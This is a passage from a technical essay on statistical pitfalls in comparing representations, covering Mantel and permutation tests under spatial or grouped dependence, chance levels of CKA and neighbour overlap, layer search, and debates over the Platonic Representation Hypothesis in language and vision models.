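One fix is to shuffle only in ways that preserve the dependence, as with the islands. *Drivers of gut microbiome variation within and between groups* (2022), a study of wild primates in Madagascar, did this in its Mantel tests by moving all the samples from the same animal as a block. This works when the data divide into clear groups and there are enough groups to shuffle, but with only four islands, even a perfect match can't be significant.

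On a continuous map, the researcher can shift one variable relative to the other, a method called shift permutation. Values that move past one edge of the map usually re-enter at the opposite edge. The shift preserves each variable's spatial pattern but breaks any link between the two. The method requires at least one variable to be available on a regular grid.

Mrkvička and colleagues found that this wrapping causes false positives. It joins areas that were far apart, which leaves a break in the autocorrelation of every shifted map but not of the real one. When they took the shifted values from a larger map, so no wrapping was needed, the excess false positives disappeared.

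They propose leaving out the wrapping and using only the area where the two maps still overlap. Longer shifts leave fewer sites, which makes the covariances noisier. To correct for this, the researcher subtracts the average covariance from each one and multiplies the result by the square root of the number of sites used to compute it. This gave fewer false positives than wrapping and the highest power of the methods they compared. *Nonparametric testing of the covariate significance for spatial point patterns* (2022) cites evidence that the method keeps to its nominal error rate even under strong autocorrelation. The researcher must still choose how far to shift, because short shifts may not break the link between the maps and long ones discard data.

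*Robust Nonparametric Testing Approaches for Spatial Regression* (Wi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends shifting to cases with other explanatory variables. The method first removes the effects of those variables from the outcome, then shifts the variable of interest across what remains. One of the paper's statistics, distance covariance, is closely related to Mantel's Z. It subtracts row and column averages from both distance matrices before multiplying them entry by entry, and it can detect nonlinear relationships. In simulations, the method kept its error rate at the nominal level.

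### Testing the values instead of the distances

A corrected t-test, developed by Clifford, Richardson and Hémon in 1989 and modified by Dutilleul in 1993, avoids permutation. The researcher correlates the values at the sites, estimates each variable's autocorrelation, and tests the correlation using the effective sample size instead of the number of sites. The test is simple to use if each site has one value per variable. Guillot and Rousset say it can be adapted to several variables, but matrices of purely pairwise data, such as travel costs, would need further work.

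A mixed model describes the outcome as an effect of the explanatory variable plus a random smooth surface. The analyst estimates both together, then tests whether the effect is zero. Guillot and Rousset favour this approach because its assumptions are explicit and it can handle outcomes such as counts. They expect the tests to be valid in large samples if the model is right.

Smaller samples can still produce too many false positives. In Wi and colleagues' simulations, tests that assumed a particular form for the trend and the autocorrelation had false positive rates of 10% to 20% at a nominal level of 5%. The rates were too high even when the assumptions were correct.

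### Moran spectral randomization

Crabot and colleagues kept the Mantel statistic and replaced only the shuffling, using Moran spectral randomization, which also works for irregularly placed sites. The method starts from a weighting matrix that records which sites are neighbours and how strongly each pair is connected. After the matrix is centred, its eigenvectors are uncorrelated map patterns v<sub>1</sub>, v<sub>2</sub> and so on, ranging from broad gradients to fine alternation between neighbours. Any variable x on the map is a weighted sum of these patterns.

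A standard measure of autocorrelation, Moran's index, depends only on the squared correlation of x with each pattern:

$$I(x)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mathrm{cor}^2(v_i,x)$$

where λ<sub>i</sub> measures how alike neighbouring sites are in pattern i. The method builds random new variables with the same index. In its strictest form it keeps every squared correlation and changes only the signs, so a broad rise towards the north may become a rise towards the south. The new map is as smooth as the old one at every scale, but its features are in different places. The researcher computes distances from the new variable, correlates them with the other matrix, and repeats this many times to get a null distribution. Subtracting the average of these correlations from the observed one also corrects the upward shift.

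Crabot and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each scenario. The false positive rate stayed close to 5% at every level of autocorrelation they tried, and the method detected real relationships about as well as the ordinary Mantel test. But they ran the method with the same neighbour network that had generated the data. With a different network, the false positive rate rose to 11.5%. When they chose the best-fitting of five candidate networks, which always included the true one, the rate was 4.9%.

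The method accepts only continuous variables. If the data exist only as distances, the researcher must first convert them into coordinates, which assumes that the distances behave like straight-line distances.

*Unpacking lithic assemblage variability in the Early Upper Palaeolithic* (2026) analyzed collections of stone tools from Iberia. A partial Mantel test gave a correlation of 0.35 between differences in the tools and distances between the sites, with a p-value below 0.001. Moran spectral randomization raised the p-value to 0.0052 or 0.0172, depending on a setting. Both values are significant at the 5% level, but only the lower one is significant at the 1% level.

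### Stricter thresholds

Some ecologists keep the ordinary shuffle but require a smaller p-value. *Using simulations to evaluate Mantel‐based methods for assessing landscape resistance* traces a threshold of 0.005 to several earlier papers, including one by Oden and Sokal. Quilodrán and colleagues suggest dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the ratio of the actual false positive rate to 5%. The simple test's false positive rate reaches a maximum of 40%, eight times the intended rate, so its threshold would be about 0.006.

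They call this stricter threshold conservative, but that assumes false positives fall in proportion to the threshold. If the shuffled and true correlations both follow normal distributions centred on zero, and the true ones vary so much more that 40% pass at 0.05, about 35% will still pass at 0.006. The stricter threshold moves the cut-off only slightly further out, and the shuffled distribution is still several times too narrow.

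## Whether sets of concepts have the same problem as map data

RSA's label-shuffling test is the Mantel test, and recent studies use it under both names. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) calls it the Mantel test when comparing a language model with people. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) uses the same test but calls its analysis RSA.

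The test gave false positives up to 55% of the time on Guillot and Rousset's unrelated maps. They were writing about biology, so extending their result to concepts is an argument by analogy. The analogy holds only if something makes concepts depend on one another the way location does for sites on a map.

### What plays the part of space

Neighbouring sites on a map tend to be alike in almost everything, and so do concepts like sparrow and robin. Both birds have wings and beaks, and they are similar in size and habitat, so a system that represents almost any feature of animals will give them similar vectors. Shuffling the labels can give "sparrow" the vector for "spanner" while "robin" keeps a bird's vector, which no sensible system would do.

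Taxonomy is the most obvious counterpart to space, but there are others. Equally common words tend to occur in similar kinds of text. Words with similar spellings give an image model similar inputs. Slow changes in a brain recording affect the responses to pictures that a volunteer sees one after another in similar ways. Cities and languages have real geographic locations, and months, years and words such as "warm" and "hot" have an order.

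Some items even have a location in a room. In *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) modelled how visitors moved among 13 exhibits in a museum gallery. They tested whether the same visitors approached both exhibits in pairs that interacted in the model. They shuffled the exhibit labels, then used a partial correlation to control for the distance between exhibits, and concluded that proximity did not explain the result. But a partial correlation removes only the linear effect of distance, a weakness it shares with the partial Mantel test used in ecology.

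### A hundred concepts in five groups

Suppose a researcher compares a model with people on 100 concepts, 20 each from animals, foods, clothes, tools and vehicles. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that both the model and people place the five groups at positions 1 to 5 on a line, with every concept in a group at the same position. The model's order of the groups is unrelated to people's.

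There are 120 ways to match one order with the other. The correlation between the two tables of distances averages 0.43 across all of them and is never below 0.15. It is always positive because the 950 pairs within groups have a distance of 0 in both systems.

Free shuffling breaks up the groups, so its correlations average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Even the worst match, 0.15, will almost always have a p-value of 0.0001, the lowest that 9,999 shuffles can give. This result is correct if the researcher claims that the model and people have the same five groups, but a false positive if she claims that they arrange those groups similarly.

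To test the claim about arrangement, she can shuffle whole groups, keeping their members together. Five groups have 5! = 120 arrangements, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/120, or about 0.008. In this example the minimum is 2/120, because reversing the order of the groups leaves every distance the same. If the groups differ in size, she can average the distances between each pair of groups and shuffle the resulting 5 × 5 table.

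A third option is to shuffle concepts only within their own group, which tests for agreement on finer distinctions.

| What the researcher shuffles | Number of arrangements | What a significant result is evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 concepts | About 10<sup>158</sup> | The two systems arrange concepts independently |
| Whole groups | 120 | They share the groups but arrange them independently |
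| Concepts within each group | About 10<sup>92</sup> | They share the groups and their arrangement but nothing finer |

Adding another 100 concepts to the same five groups is like sampling the same valley more densely. There are still only 120 ways to arrange whole groups, whereas ten groups of ten concepts would allow 3,628,800.

### Restricted shuffles in AI research

Some AI researchers already restrict their shuffles, which can change the results a great deal. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) correlates several metrics with a transfer score for each of 21 models, many of which belong to families. One metric, ANC, has a rank correlation of 0.84 with the score. Shuffling the scores among all the models gives a p-value of 0.0001, but shuffling them only within families gives 0.405, so the evidence for ANC comes mainly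 from differences between families. Another metric, ILO, passes both tests, with a within-family p-value of 0.014.

In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) ran images of 1,561 written words, names and invented words through vision models and compared the resulting neighbours with those in text models. They shuffled labels only among words of equal length, because words of the same length look alike whatever they mean.

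Every comparison exceeded this null, even those with an untrained network, which has no information about what words mean. Its agreement with the text models must therefore come from other features of written words, such as shared letters. Gjølbye and colleagues acknowledge that their null controls for a word's length but not for everything else about its form. The amount of overlap is more informative than the p-values. The two largest models in DINOv3, a family trained only on images, shared 12–14% of each word's ten nearest neighbours with the text models. Vision models whose vectors showed no detectable structure of meaning shared at most 5%.

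Word frequency is harder to handle because it has no natural groups. A researcher might let each word trade places only with words of roughly the same frequency. *Monte Carlo testing* (2026) describes how a simple test with this kind of limit can fail to control false positives even when the items are fully exchangeable. Two permitted moves in a row can take a word beyond the limit, so the real data and the shuffled data are not interchangeable. The paper's solution is to combine two shuffles, each with half the limit. Fixed frequency bands also avoid the problem, because repeated moves within a band never take a word outside it.

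### Personality traits

Geng and colleagues compared how similar 385 personality scales, such as "cowardly–brave", are to one another for people and for Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model. They made one table of similarities for each. In the human table, two scales are similar if the same fictional characters get high ratings on both. For the model's table, they had the model act out both ends of each scale and represented the scale by the difference between the average activations for the two ends. The two tables had a correlation of 0.765.

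Freely shuffling the labels gave correlations that averaged near zero with a standard deviation of 0.0037, so the observed value is about 200 standard deviations from that average. The 385 scales form 73,920 pairs, and if every pair were an independent observation, the standard deviation would be 1/√73,920, which is also 0.0037. Null distributions this narrow are common in large comparisons. When Lad and colleagues compared 205 neurons from monkey visual cortex with image and language models, 95% of the shuffled correlations were no higher than 0.02.

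The personality result shows that the model's arrangement of the scales is related to people's, but the two may agree only on a few broad clusters. Two principal components, one related to intellect and the other to warmth, account for 59% of the variance in the model's trait vectors.

Geng and colleagues checked whether near-synonyms explained the match. They linked any two scales whose correlation in the human data was at least 0.8, positive or negative. They then dropped every pair of scales connected by a chain of these links, which removed about a fifth of the pairs and lowered the model-human correlation to 0.708. To remove that many pairs, at least one cluster of linked scales must contain more than 80 scales.

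This control changes the score but doesn't restrict the shuffle. If one cluster has 80 scales and another has 40, the 3,200 pairs between them stay in the table, even though they mostly repeat the same comparison.

As a rough calculation, suppose the scales amounted to ten independent clusters of equal size. Ten clusters form 45 pairs, so chance correlations between clusters would have a standard deviation of about 1/√45, or 0.15. That is 40 times the reported figure, but 0.708 would still be nearly five standard deviations from zero. With five clusters, the standard deviation would be 0.32, and 0.708 would be only a little over two standard deviations from zero. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation unless there are very few independent clusters, but the correlation is much weaker evidence than it would be at 200 standard deviations from zero.

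The prompts could also have raised the score, because they named the characters whom people had rated highest or lowest on each scale. Two scales with the same characters at their extremes would have similar prompts as well as similar human ratings. Shuffling the labels would not have revealed this effect. On 220 scales, the correlation was 0.775 with the names and 0.635 without them.

### Odours

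*Odor Map by LLM Inference of Verbal Descriptions* (Harada, Aleixandre and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with people on 160 odours. The human data come from a 1985 study in which panellists rated how well descriptors fitted each odour. The model received only the names of the odours. It either rated the similarity of each pair or wrote a description of each odour, which an embedding model then turned into a vector.

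| Method | Mantel correlation with people | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings | 0.332 | 0.001 |
| Descriptions | 0.295 | 0.001 |
| Descriptions with optimised prompts | 0.345 | 0.001 |

Each p-value is evidence against a correlation of zero. The test does not compare the methods with each other, so it does not show that 0.345 is reliably better than 0.332.

Chemical similarity may cause the same problem for odours that spatial proximity causes for map data. Harada and colleagues observe that chemicals with the same functional group, such as alcohols or carboxylic acids, are close together in both the human map and the model's map. Many names also indicate the group, as in "isovaleric acid" and "3-hexanol". A model that only grouped acids with acids and alcohols with alcohols might therefore pass the test. Shuffling the odours within each chemical group would show whether the two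 maps agree on anything beyond the grouping. The same question arises for emotion words, which researchers also test by shuffling without restricting which items can be swapped.

### Related species

Biologists who compare species have a problem closer to the one with concepts, because a family tree, like a taxonomy, consists of groups within groups. In *Poor Statistical Performance of the Mantel Test in Phylogenetic Comparative Analyses*, Harmon and Glor (2010) examined the test's use in detecting whether related species have similar traits and whether two traits evolved together. Harmon (2011) summarized the result in a message to a colleague, saying that Mantel tests have low power and need correcting when the species evolved on a tree.

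*Stop Using the Mantel Test* (2008), a blog post about the simulations, recommends the test only for data that can be expressed only as pairwise distances. Human similarity ratings can meet that condition, since a volunteer may rate pairs of words without describing any word individually, but model activations don't. Even when the ratings meet it, that doesn't remove the dependence among related concepts.

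Languages are related by both descent and geography. *Future Tense and Economic Decisions* uses Mantel tests to study whether the way languages mark the future is related to how much their speakers save. It cites conflicting findings on whether these tests give false positives, including a simulation in which they did when traits spread between neighbouring groups as well as by descent.

### Brain maps and recordings

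Two maps of the cortex can match by chance for the same reason as two maps of a valley. Neuroscientists often address this with a spin test. They project one map onto a sphere, rotate it at random and correlate it with the other map. This is the spherical version of shifting a flat map. One drawback is that areas without data rotate too, leaving gaps in new places. An alternative is to generate random maps with the same autocorrelation as the real one.

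Most sets of concepts have no equivalent of this rotation. A researcher can swap the branches of a taxonomy, but real branches differ in size and depth, so a branch with many subdivisions, such as "animals", may have no similar branch to swap with.

Time creates a different problem in brain scans. The fMRI signal peaks about six seconds after the neurons respond, so the signals from successive events overlap. Researchers usually separate them by regression, which estimates one activity pattern for each condition. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, show that the estimated patterns have the covariance

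$$U+(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\Sigma X(X^\top X)^{-1}$$

where U is the true covariance between conditions, X holds the expected signal from each condition over time, and Σ describes how the noise at one moment is related to the noise at another. Everything after U comes from the timing of the task and the noise, whatever the brain region represents.

Cai and colleagues demonstrated the effect with scans from a decision task that had 16 states, some of which often followed certain others. In an RSA of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, the states grouped much as they did in the task. They then ran the same analysis on random noise and got nearly the same result. The similarities from noise explained 84% of the variance in those from the real scans.

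A model of the task's structure would probably match such a matrix, and the match would be significant in a label-shuffling test. That result would be correct in a sense, because the matrix does contain the order of the task. Comparing patterns from separate scanning runs reduces the bias, and Cai and colleagues propose estimating the similarities directly from the raw recordings.

Comparisons between language models and brains can go wrong in a related way. Many studies fit a regression from a model's activations to brain activity and test it on other scans. If the researcher assigns scans to the training and test sets at random, most test scans will have a training scan from a few seconds earlier or later. The regression can then predict test scans from their closeness in time to training scans. In 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues found that, with random splits, a feature that encoded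 only this closeness predicted brain activity better than language models did. Assigning whole continuous stretches of the recording to one set or the other greatly reduces the problem.

### Arcs and waves in principal components

Smooth variation can also produce shapes that look meaningful. Geneticists used to map the principal components of human genetic data and interpret the gradients and waves as traces of ancient migrations. In 2008, John Novembre and Matthew Stephens showed that such shapes also arise when people simply have children with others who live nearby. In *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (2012), Frichot, Schoville and colleagues likewise attribute periodic shapes to local correlations in gene frequencies, and offer a method for removing the shapes.

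The mathematics is the same for concepts. Suppose items have positions t between 0 and 1 on a line, and the similarity of two items falls smoothly with the distance between them. The principal components are then approximately cosine waves:

$$v_k(t)=\cos(k\pi t),\qquad k=1,2,3,\ldots$$

The component v<sub>1</sub> falls steadily from one end of the line to the other, while v<sub>2</sub> is high at both ends and low in the middle. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, v<sub>2</sub> equals 2v<sub>1</sub>² − 1, so plotting v<sub>2</sub> against v<sub>1</sub> gives an arch. If the items lie on a circle instead, the two largest components are a sine and a cosine, and the plot is a ring.

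*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) reports shapes like these in language models. The dates of the year and the names of colours each form a bent loop in an OpenAI embedding model, and the years of the twentieth century form a winding curve in GPT-2, an early language model. The rank correlation between the years and their positions along the curve is over 0.99.

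Modell and colleagues prove that if cosine similarity falls smoothly as two nearby values move apart, distance along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept. They suggest that the bends help the model by letting later layers compute more functions of the year in a single linear step. That may be true, but the bends alone are weak evidence for it, because smoothness is enough to produce them.

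The order of the years is evidence about the model, since unrelated vectors for 1950 and 1951 would not form a curve. The arch and the waves add little further evidence. If one component is high for the 1900s and 1990s and low for the 1940s, a researcher who calls it a "wartime" feature could be repeating the geneticists' mistake. Similarly, if texts often mention nearby cities together, a model may give those cities similar vectors, and its largest components will then look like a map whether or not the model uses one to answer questions.

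### When the shared structure is the finding

The analogy with ecology breaks down because the shared structure an ecologist needs to control for may be what a researcher comparing a model with people wants to find. An ecologist already knows that rainfall and beetle colour both vary smoothly across a region, and wants to know whether they are otherwise related. The researcher may want to know whether the model and people both group birds with birds. If the null keeps the birds together, the test counts that shared grouping as part of the baseline.

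Suppose, for example, that a model and people both place the 12 months evenly around a circle in calendar order. Of the 479,001,600 ways to shuffle the months, only 24 match perfectly, so the p-value is 5 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. If the researcher instead rotates the calendar, so that January becomes February and so on, every rotation matches perfectly and the p-value is 1. Free shuffling is the right test of whether the model has the months in order. Rotation tests whether the model and people agree on anything about particular months beyond that order, and in this example they don't.

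Frequency, spelling and the order of presentation are more like space in ecology. If a model grouped rare words together and people judged them similar for some other reason, few researchers would call this a shared concept. A test of a claim about meaning should therefore use a null that preserves these features. The null should not preserve the taxonomy if the claim is about taxonomy.

What free shuffling can show also depends on how the researcher chose the items. Concepts drawn independently at random from a larger population, as the methods of Schütt and colleagues assume, are exchangeable even if many of them turn out to be birds. For such concepts, a small p-value from free shuffling is good evidence that the two arrangements are related across the whole population, although it doesn't show whether taxonomy, frequency or something else relates them. But researchers often choose a few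 categories first and fill each one with words. If they want to generalise to other categories, a list of 100 words in five categories has only five independent units, which are the categories.

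## How dimension, sample size and layer search raise chance similarity

The chance baseline for a similarity score depends on the measure. Unrelated representations score about zero on RSA, but two sets of random vectors can score 0.8 on linear CKA, the version of CKA that uses ordinary inner products.

### Why random vectors get a high CKA

Suppose systems A and B both assign each of n items a vector of d numbers, all drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, so A's vectors are unrelated to B's. Each system has a table of the inner products between its item vectors, and the numerator of CKA is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables.

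The diagonal of each table holds the inner product of every item with itself. This is a sum of d squares and comes to about d, so the n diagonal entries add about nd² to the numerator. The inner products of different items are negative as often as positive, and their products roughly cancel. In the denominator, however, these entries are squared and can't cancel. Each has an average square of d, and there are about n² of them, which adds n²d. Centring the tables barely changes the result:

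$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

| Items (n) | d = 64 | d = 768 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 1,024 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

When d equals n, the score is 0.5, even though the two tables share only the fact that every item resembles itself more than it resembles anything else, which is true in any system. As d grows, random vectors become closer to orthogonal, and the diagonal dominates both tables.

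*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that the inflation remains even when the systems are related. Suppose half the variance of each vector comes from a signal that both systems share. With unlimited items, CKA would be 0.25. With 1,024 items and 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.85, close to the 0.80 for two systems that share nothing.

Real layers have lower chance levels than random vectors, because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives the exact average of linear CKA over all shuffles of one system's items:

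$$\frac{\sqrt{P_A P_B}}{n-1},\qquad P=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where the λ<sub>i</sub> are the variances along a system's principal components. P is an effective number of dimensions. It is 100 if 100 components have equal variance and close to 1 if a single component has nearly all of it. The paper computed the highest chance level of any layer in LLaMA-1, an open-weight family of language models, when compared with vision models on 1,024 items. It averaged 0.18 for the model with 7 billion parameters and 0.22 for the one with 30 billion. That is far below 0.8, but it rises with the size of the model.

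The chance level of neighbour overlap doesn't depend on dimension. If the two systems are unrelated, each of an item's k neighbours in A has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being among its k neighbours in B, so the average overlap is k/(n − 1). With 1,024 items and k = 10, that is just under 0.01.

RSA leaves out the diagonal and subtracts the average distance, so its correlation averages exactly zero over all shuffles, whatever the dimension. Debiased CKA, which leaves out the diagonal and corrects for its effects, also averages zero.

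### Taking the best of many layers

Researchers often compare every layer of a language model with every layer of a vision model and report the highest score, because nobody knows in advance which layers should match. For 51 pairings of a LLaMA-1 model with a vision model, this meant comparing 47,520 layer pairs, an average of more than 900 per pairing.

The highest of many noisy scores is higher than a typical one, even when all of them are due to chance. If the chance scores have an average of μ and a spread of σ, and large deviations are as rare as in a normal distribution, Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum of M scores is at most

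$$\mu+3\sigma\sqrt{\ln M}$$

This bound holds even if the layers are correlated. It grows slowly with the number of layer pairs, and going from 100 pairs to 10,000 increases the last term by only about 40%. In the paper's simulations with layers of pure noise, the highest CKA was greater for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

Layer search also raises the score because layers differ in their effective number of dimensions, and so in their chance levels. A deeper model is more likely to include a layer with a high chance level. *From Plato to Aristotle* finds that this second effect matters far more than the first in real models. After shuffling, the best CKA exceeded the highest chance level of any single layer pair by only 0.00006 on average.

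### The claim at stake

These chance levels matter most for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. Some people have taken this as a reason to train on text alone, since every kind of data would lead to the same representation.

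Huh and colleagues' main evidence for convergence was neighbour overlap on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Vision models processed the pictures, language models processed the captions, and more capable language models had a higher overlap with the vision models. The trend was weak when Huh and colleagues used CKA instead. Larger models also tend to be wider and deeper, so some similarity scores would rise with capability even if the representations did not converge.

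### Calibrating against shuffled items

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They shuffle the items of one model, using the same order at every layer, and repeat the whole search for the best layer pair. After up to 500 shuffles, they set a threshold τ at the 95th percentile of the resulting scores, with the real score included among them. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

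The calibrated score is 0 if the real score s doesn't exceed the threshold τ, and 1 if the match is perfect. In the random-vector example with a half-shared signal, s is 0.85 and τ is about 0.80, so the calibrated score is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, the same value an unlimited number of items would give.

They applied this to the 1,024 captioned pictures, pairing each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, for 204 pairs. They then correlated the results for each score with the language models' capability.

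| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration weakened the evidence that CKA grows with capability, but all 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than chance by both CKA and neighbour overlap.

Another test used a form of CKA that counts only very close items and is sensitive to exact distances. After calibration, this score fell to zero for most pairs. So the models' representations increasingly share the same neighbours, but not the same distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis, since systems with the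 same distances must also have the same neighbours. Huh and colleagues' main evidence still holds, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one they drew.

The result for debiased CKA is puzzling because its chance level is zero at every layer, so calibration should subtract about the same small amount from every model and leave the trend unchanged. When *From Plato to Aristotle* used the same estimator on 187 pairs, the correlation fell only from 0.37 to 0.36. The paper could not explain the difference.

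### Whether calibration removed a real trend

*From Plato to Aristotle* objects that the threshold and the score can come from different layers. The threshold for the best layer pair is close to the highest chance level of any layer pair, but the observed score may come from a pair whose chance level is much lower.

In BLOOMZ, a family of language models with 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters, the best matches were mostly in the last tenth of the network, while the highest chance levels were mostly in the first two layers. From the smallest model to the largest, the best CKA rose from 0.336 to 0.384 and the threshold rose from 0.135 to 0.184. Subtracting the threshold from the best CKA removed the upward trend, because the margin stayed at 0.20. The layer pairs that produced the best scores had thresholds of only 0.107 to 0.121, and subtracting those instead kept most of the trend.

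The paper compared four families of language models. Each trend in the table below is the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with a vision model, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Best layer pair, raw | Best layer pair, calibrated | Middle layers, calibrated | Last layers, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
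| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

If the researcher fixes the layers in advance, CKA still increases with size after calibration in every family. The paper concludes that global convergence remains an open question.

That seems right, although the evidence for convergence is also thin. The mismatch between layers doesn't explain LLaMA-1, where the best scores and the highest chance levels both came from late layers. Subtracting the threshold of the highest-scoring layer pair left the trend at −0.91, because chance similarity in those layers grew faster than the score. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA were also each tested at only three sizes, which have six possible orders, so even a perfect trend has a p-value of 1/6.

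The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the vectors. Huh and colleagues clipped unusually large values before normalising each vector. Without the clipping, the calibrated trends for BLOOMZ's middle layers reversed, to −1.00 for CKA and −0.92 for neighbour overlap, so a few outlying units can affect even the score whose trend remained after calibration.

The size of the original loss is uncertain too. *From Plato to Aristotle* found that the correlation between CKA and capability fell only from 0.50 to 0.40 across its own 187 pairs. It did not include the largest LLaMA-1 model, which has 65 billion parameters.

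### How local the surviving agreement is

In a collection of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, but they may not be very similar to it. If the collection has only a few pictures of cars, those will be a car's neighbours in both a vision model and a language model. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose in the vision model and a caption about the same make in the language model.

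*Back into Plato's Cave* tested this by adding items. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. The models then shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred, though this is still far above the chance rate of less than one in a million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. When k was set to 1% of the items, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew.

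Likewise, with a million items, the trend with capability disappeared at k = 10 and returned when k was 1% of the collection. The paper argues that the "local" agreement that survived calibration is agreement about broad categories.

According to *From Plato to Aristotle*, the fall is at least partly a change of scale. An item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection, so the test becomes stricter as the collection grows. On collections of 256 to 16,384 pictures, each doubling multiplied the typical overlap between vision and language models by about 0.67. The factor was 0.86 for two vision models and 0.99 for copies of one language model trained from different random starts, while chance alone would give 0.5. The stricter test applies to all three comparisons, so the steeper fall between vision and language models suggests that their close neighbours really do differ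 more. The two papers differ mainly in emphasis, since both find stable agreement at the coarser scale.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) questions the word "local" for a different reason. Neighbour overlap is local and compares which items are related, while CKA is global and compares how strongly they are related, so the contrast between them mixes two differences. For a global measure that doesn't compare distances, the paper used the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n items with the shortest total length, and counted the links that two models' trees shared.

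On 204 pairs of vision and language models, this overlap also rose with capability after calibration, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. They then gave a shared link less weight the more its relative length differed between the models. A moderate penalty left 35% to 39% of the agreement, and a strict one left less than 6%. The rise with capability also flattened. They conclude that networks converge in their pattern of relations, locally and globally, but much less in their distances.

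Under the strict setting, a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to less than a thousandth. An average difference of 16% would produce losses close to those reported, so distances can be fairly similar and still fail this test.

The tree also captures less global structure than it appears to, because it always links each item to its nearest neighbour. If that link were missing, adding it and removing the item's other link in the resulting loop would make the tree shorter. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, so comparing trees mostly repeats the comparison of neighbour overlap at k = 1. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance predicts, but there was no clear trend with size.

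### Comparisons with people

The human data in a comparison with a model is often just a small table of similarity judgements. RSA suits such data, and its average chance correlation doesn't rise with the model's width. CKA can be misleading if the researcher has fitted vectors to the human judgements. With 100 concepts, a random 30-dimensional human space and a random 4,096-dimensional model would have a CKA of about 0.47. Because every model is compared with the same human space, ranking models by CKA can also favour those whose variance is spread over more dimensions.

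Layer search remains a problem for RSA, especially with short lists of concepts. Twenty concepts form 190 pairs, so chance correlations have a standard deviation of roughly 0.07. If a model has 32 layers and their chance correlations are independent, the highest correlation will average about 0.15 even when there is no real relationship. Testing each layer separately at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result 81% of the time. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real figures will be lower. With the 1,854 objects in THINGS, the same calculation puts the average highest chance correlation below 0.002.

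The researcher can correct for the search by shuffling the human labels, recomputing the correlation for all 32 layers and keeping the highest, as in the calibration above. The objection about mismatched layers matters less here, because the chance RSA correlation averages zero at every layer. Alternatively, she can choose the layer using some of the concepts and report the correlation for the rest.

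Calibration shares a weakness with other methods that shuffle items freely, because it assumes that the items are exchangeable. Gröger and colleagues note this assumption and say that grouped items need shuffles that preserve the grouping. In the earlier example of 100 concepts in five groups, two unrelated arrangements of the groups had an average correlation of 0.43. Free shuffling would set the threshold at about 0.03, giving a calibrated score of about 0.41 even though the two systems share only the grouping.

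## Whether matching geometry means matching computation

A similarity score, even one well above chance, describes only the distances between items at one stage of processing. A network's computation also depends on how earlier layers produce those distances and how later layers use them. Two networks have the same function if they give the same output for every input, and they carry out the same computation if they also reach that output by the same steps. Geometry is an imperfect guide to both, because networks can arrange items alike yet have different functions, and a difference in arrangement doesn't rule out the same function.

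### Four units on a circle

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives a small example of the same function with different geometry. The stimuli are compass directions. Four units have preferred directions 90° apart, and each unit's activity is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and the unit's preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. All four preferred directions can be rotated together by any angle φ.

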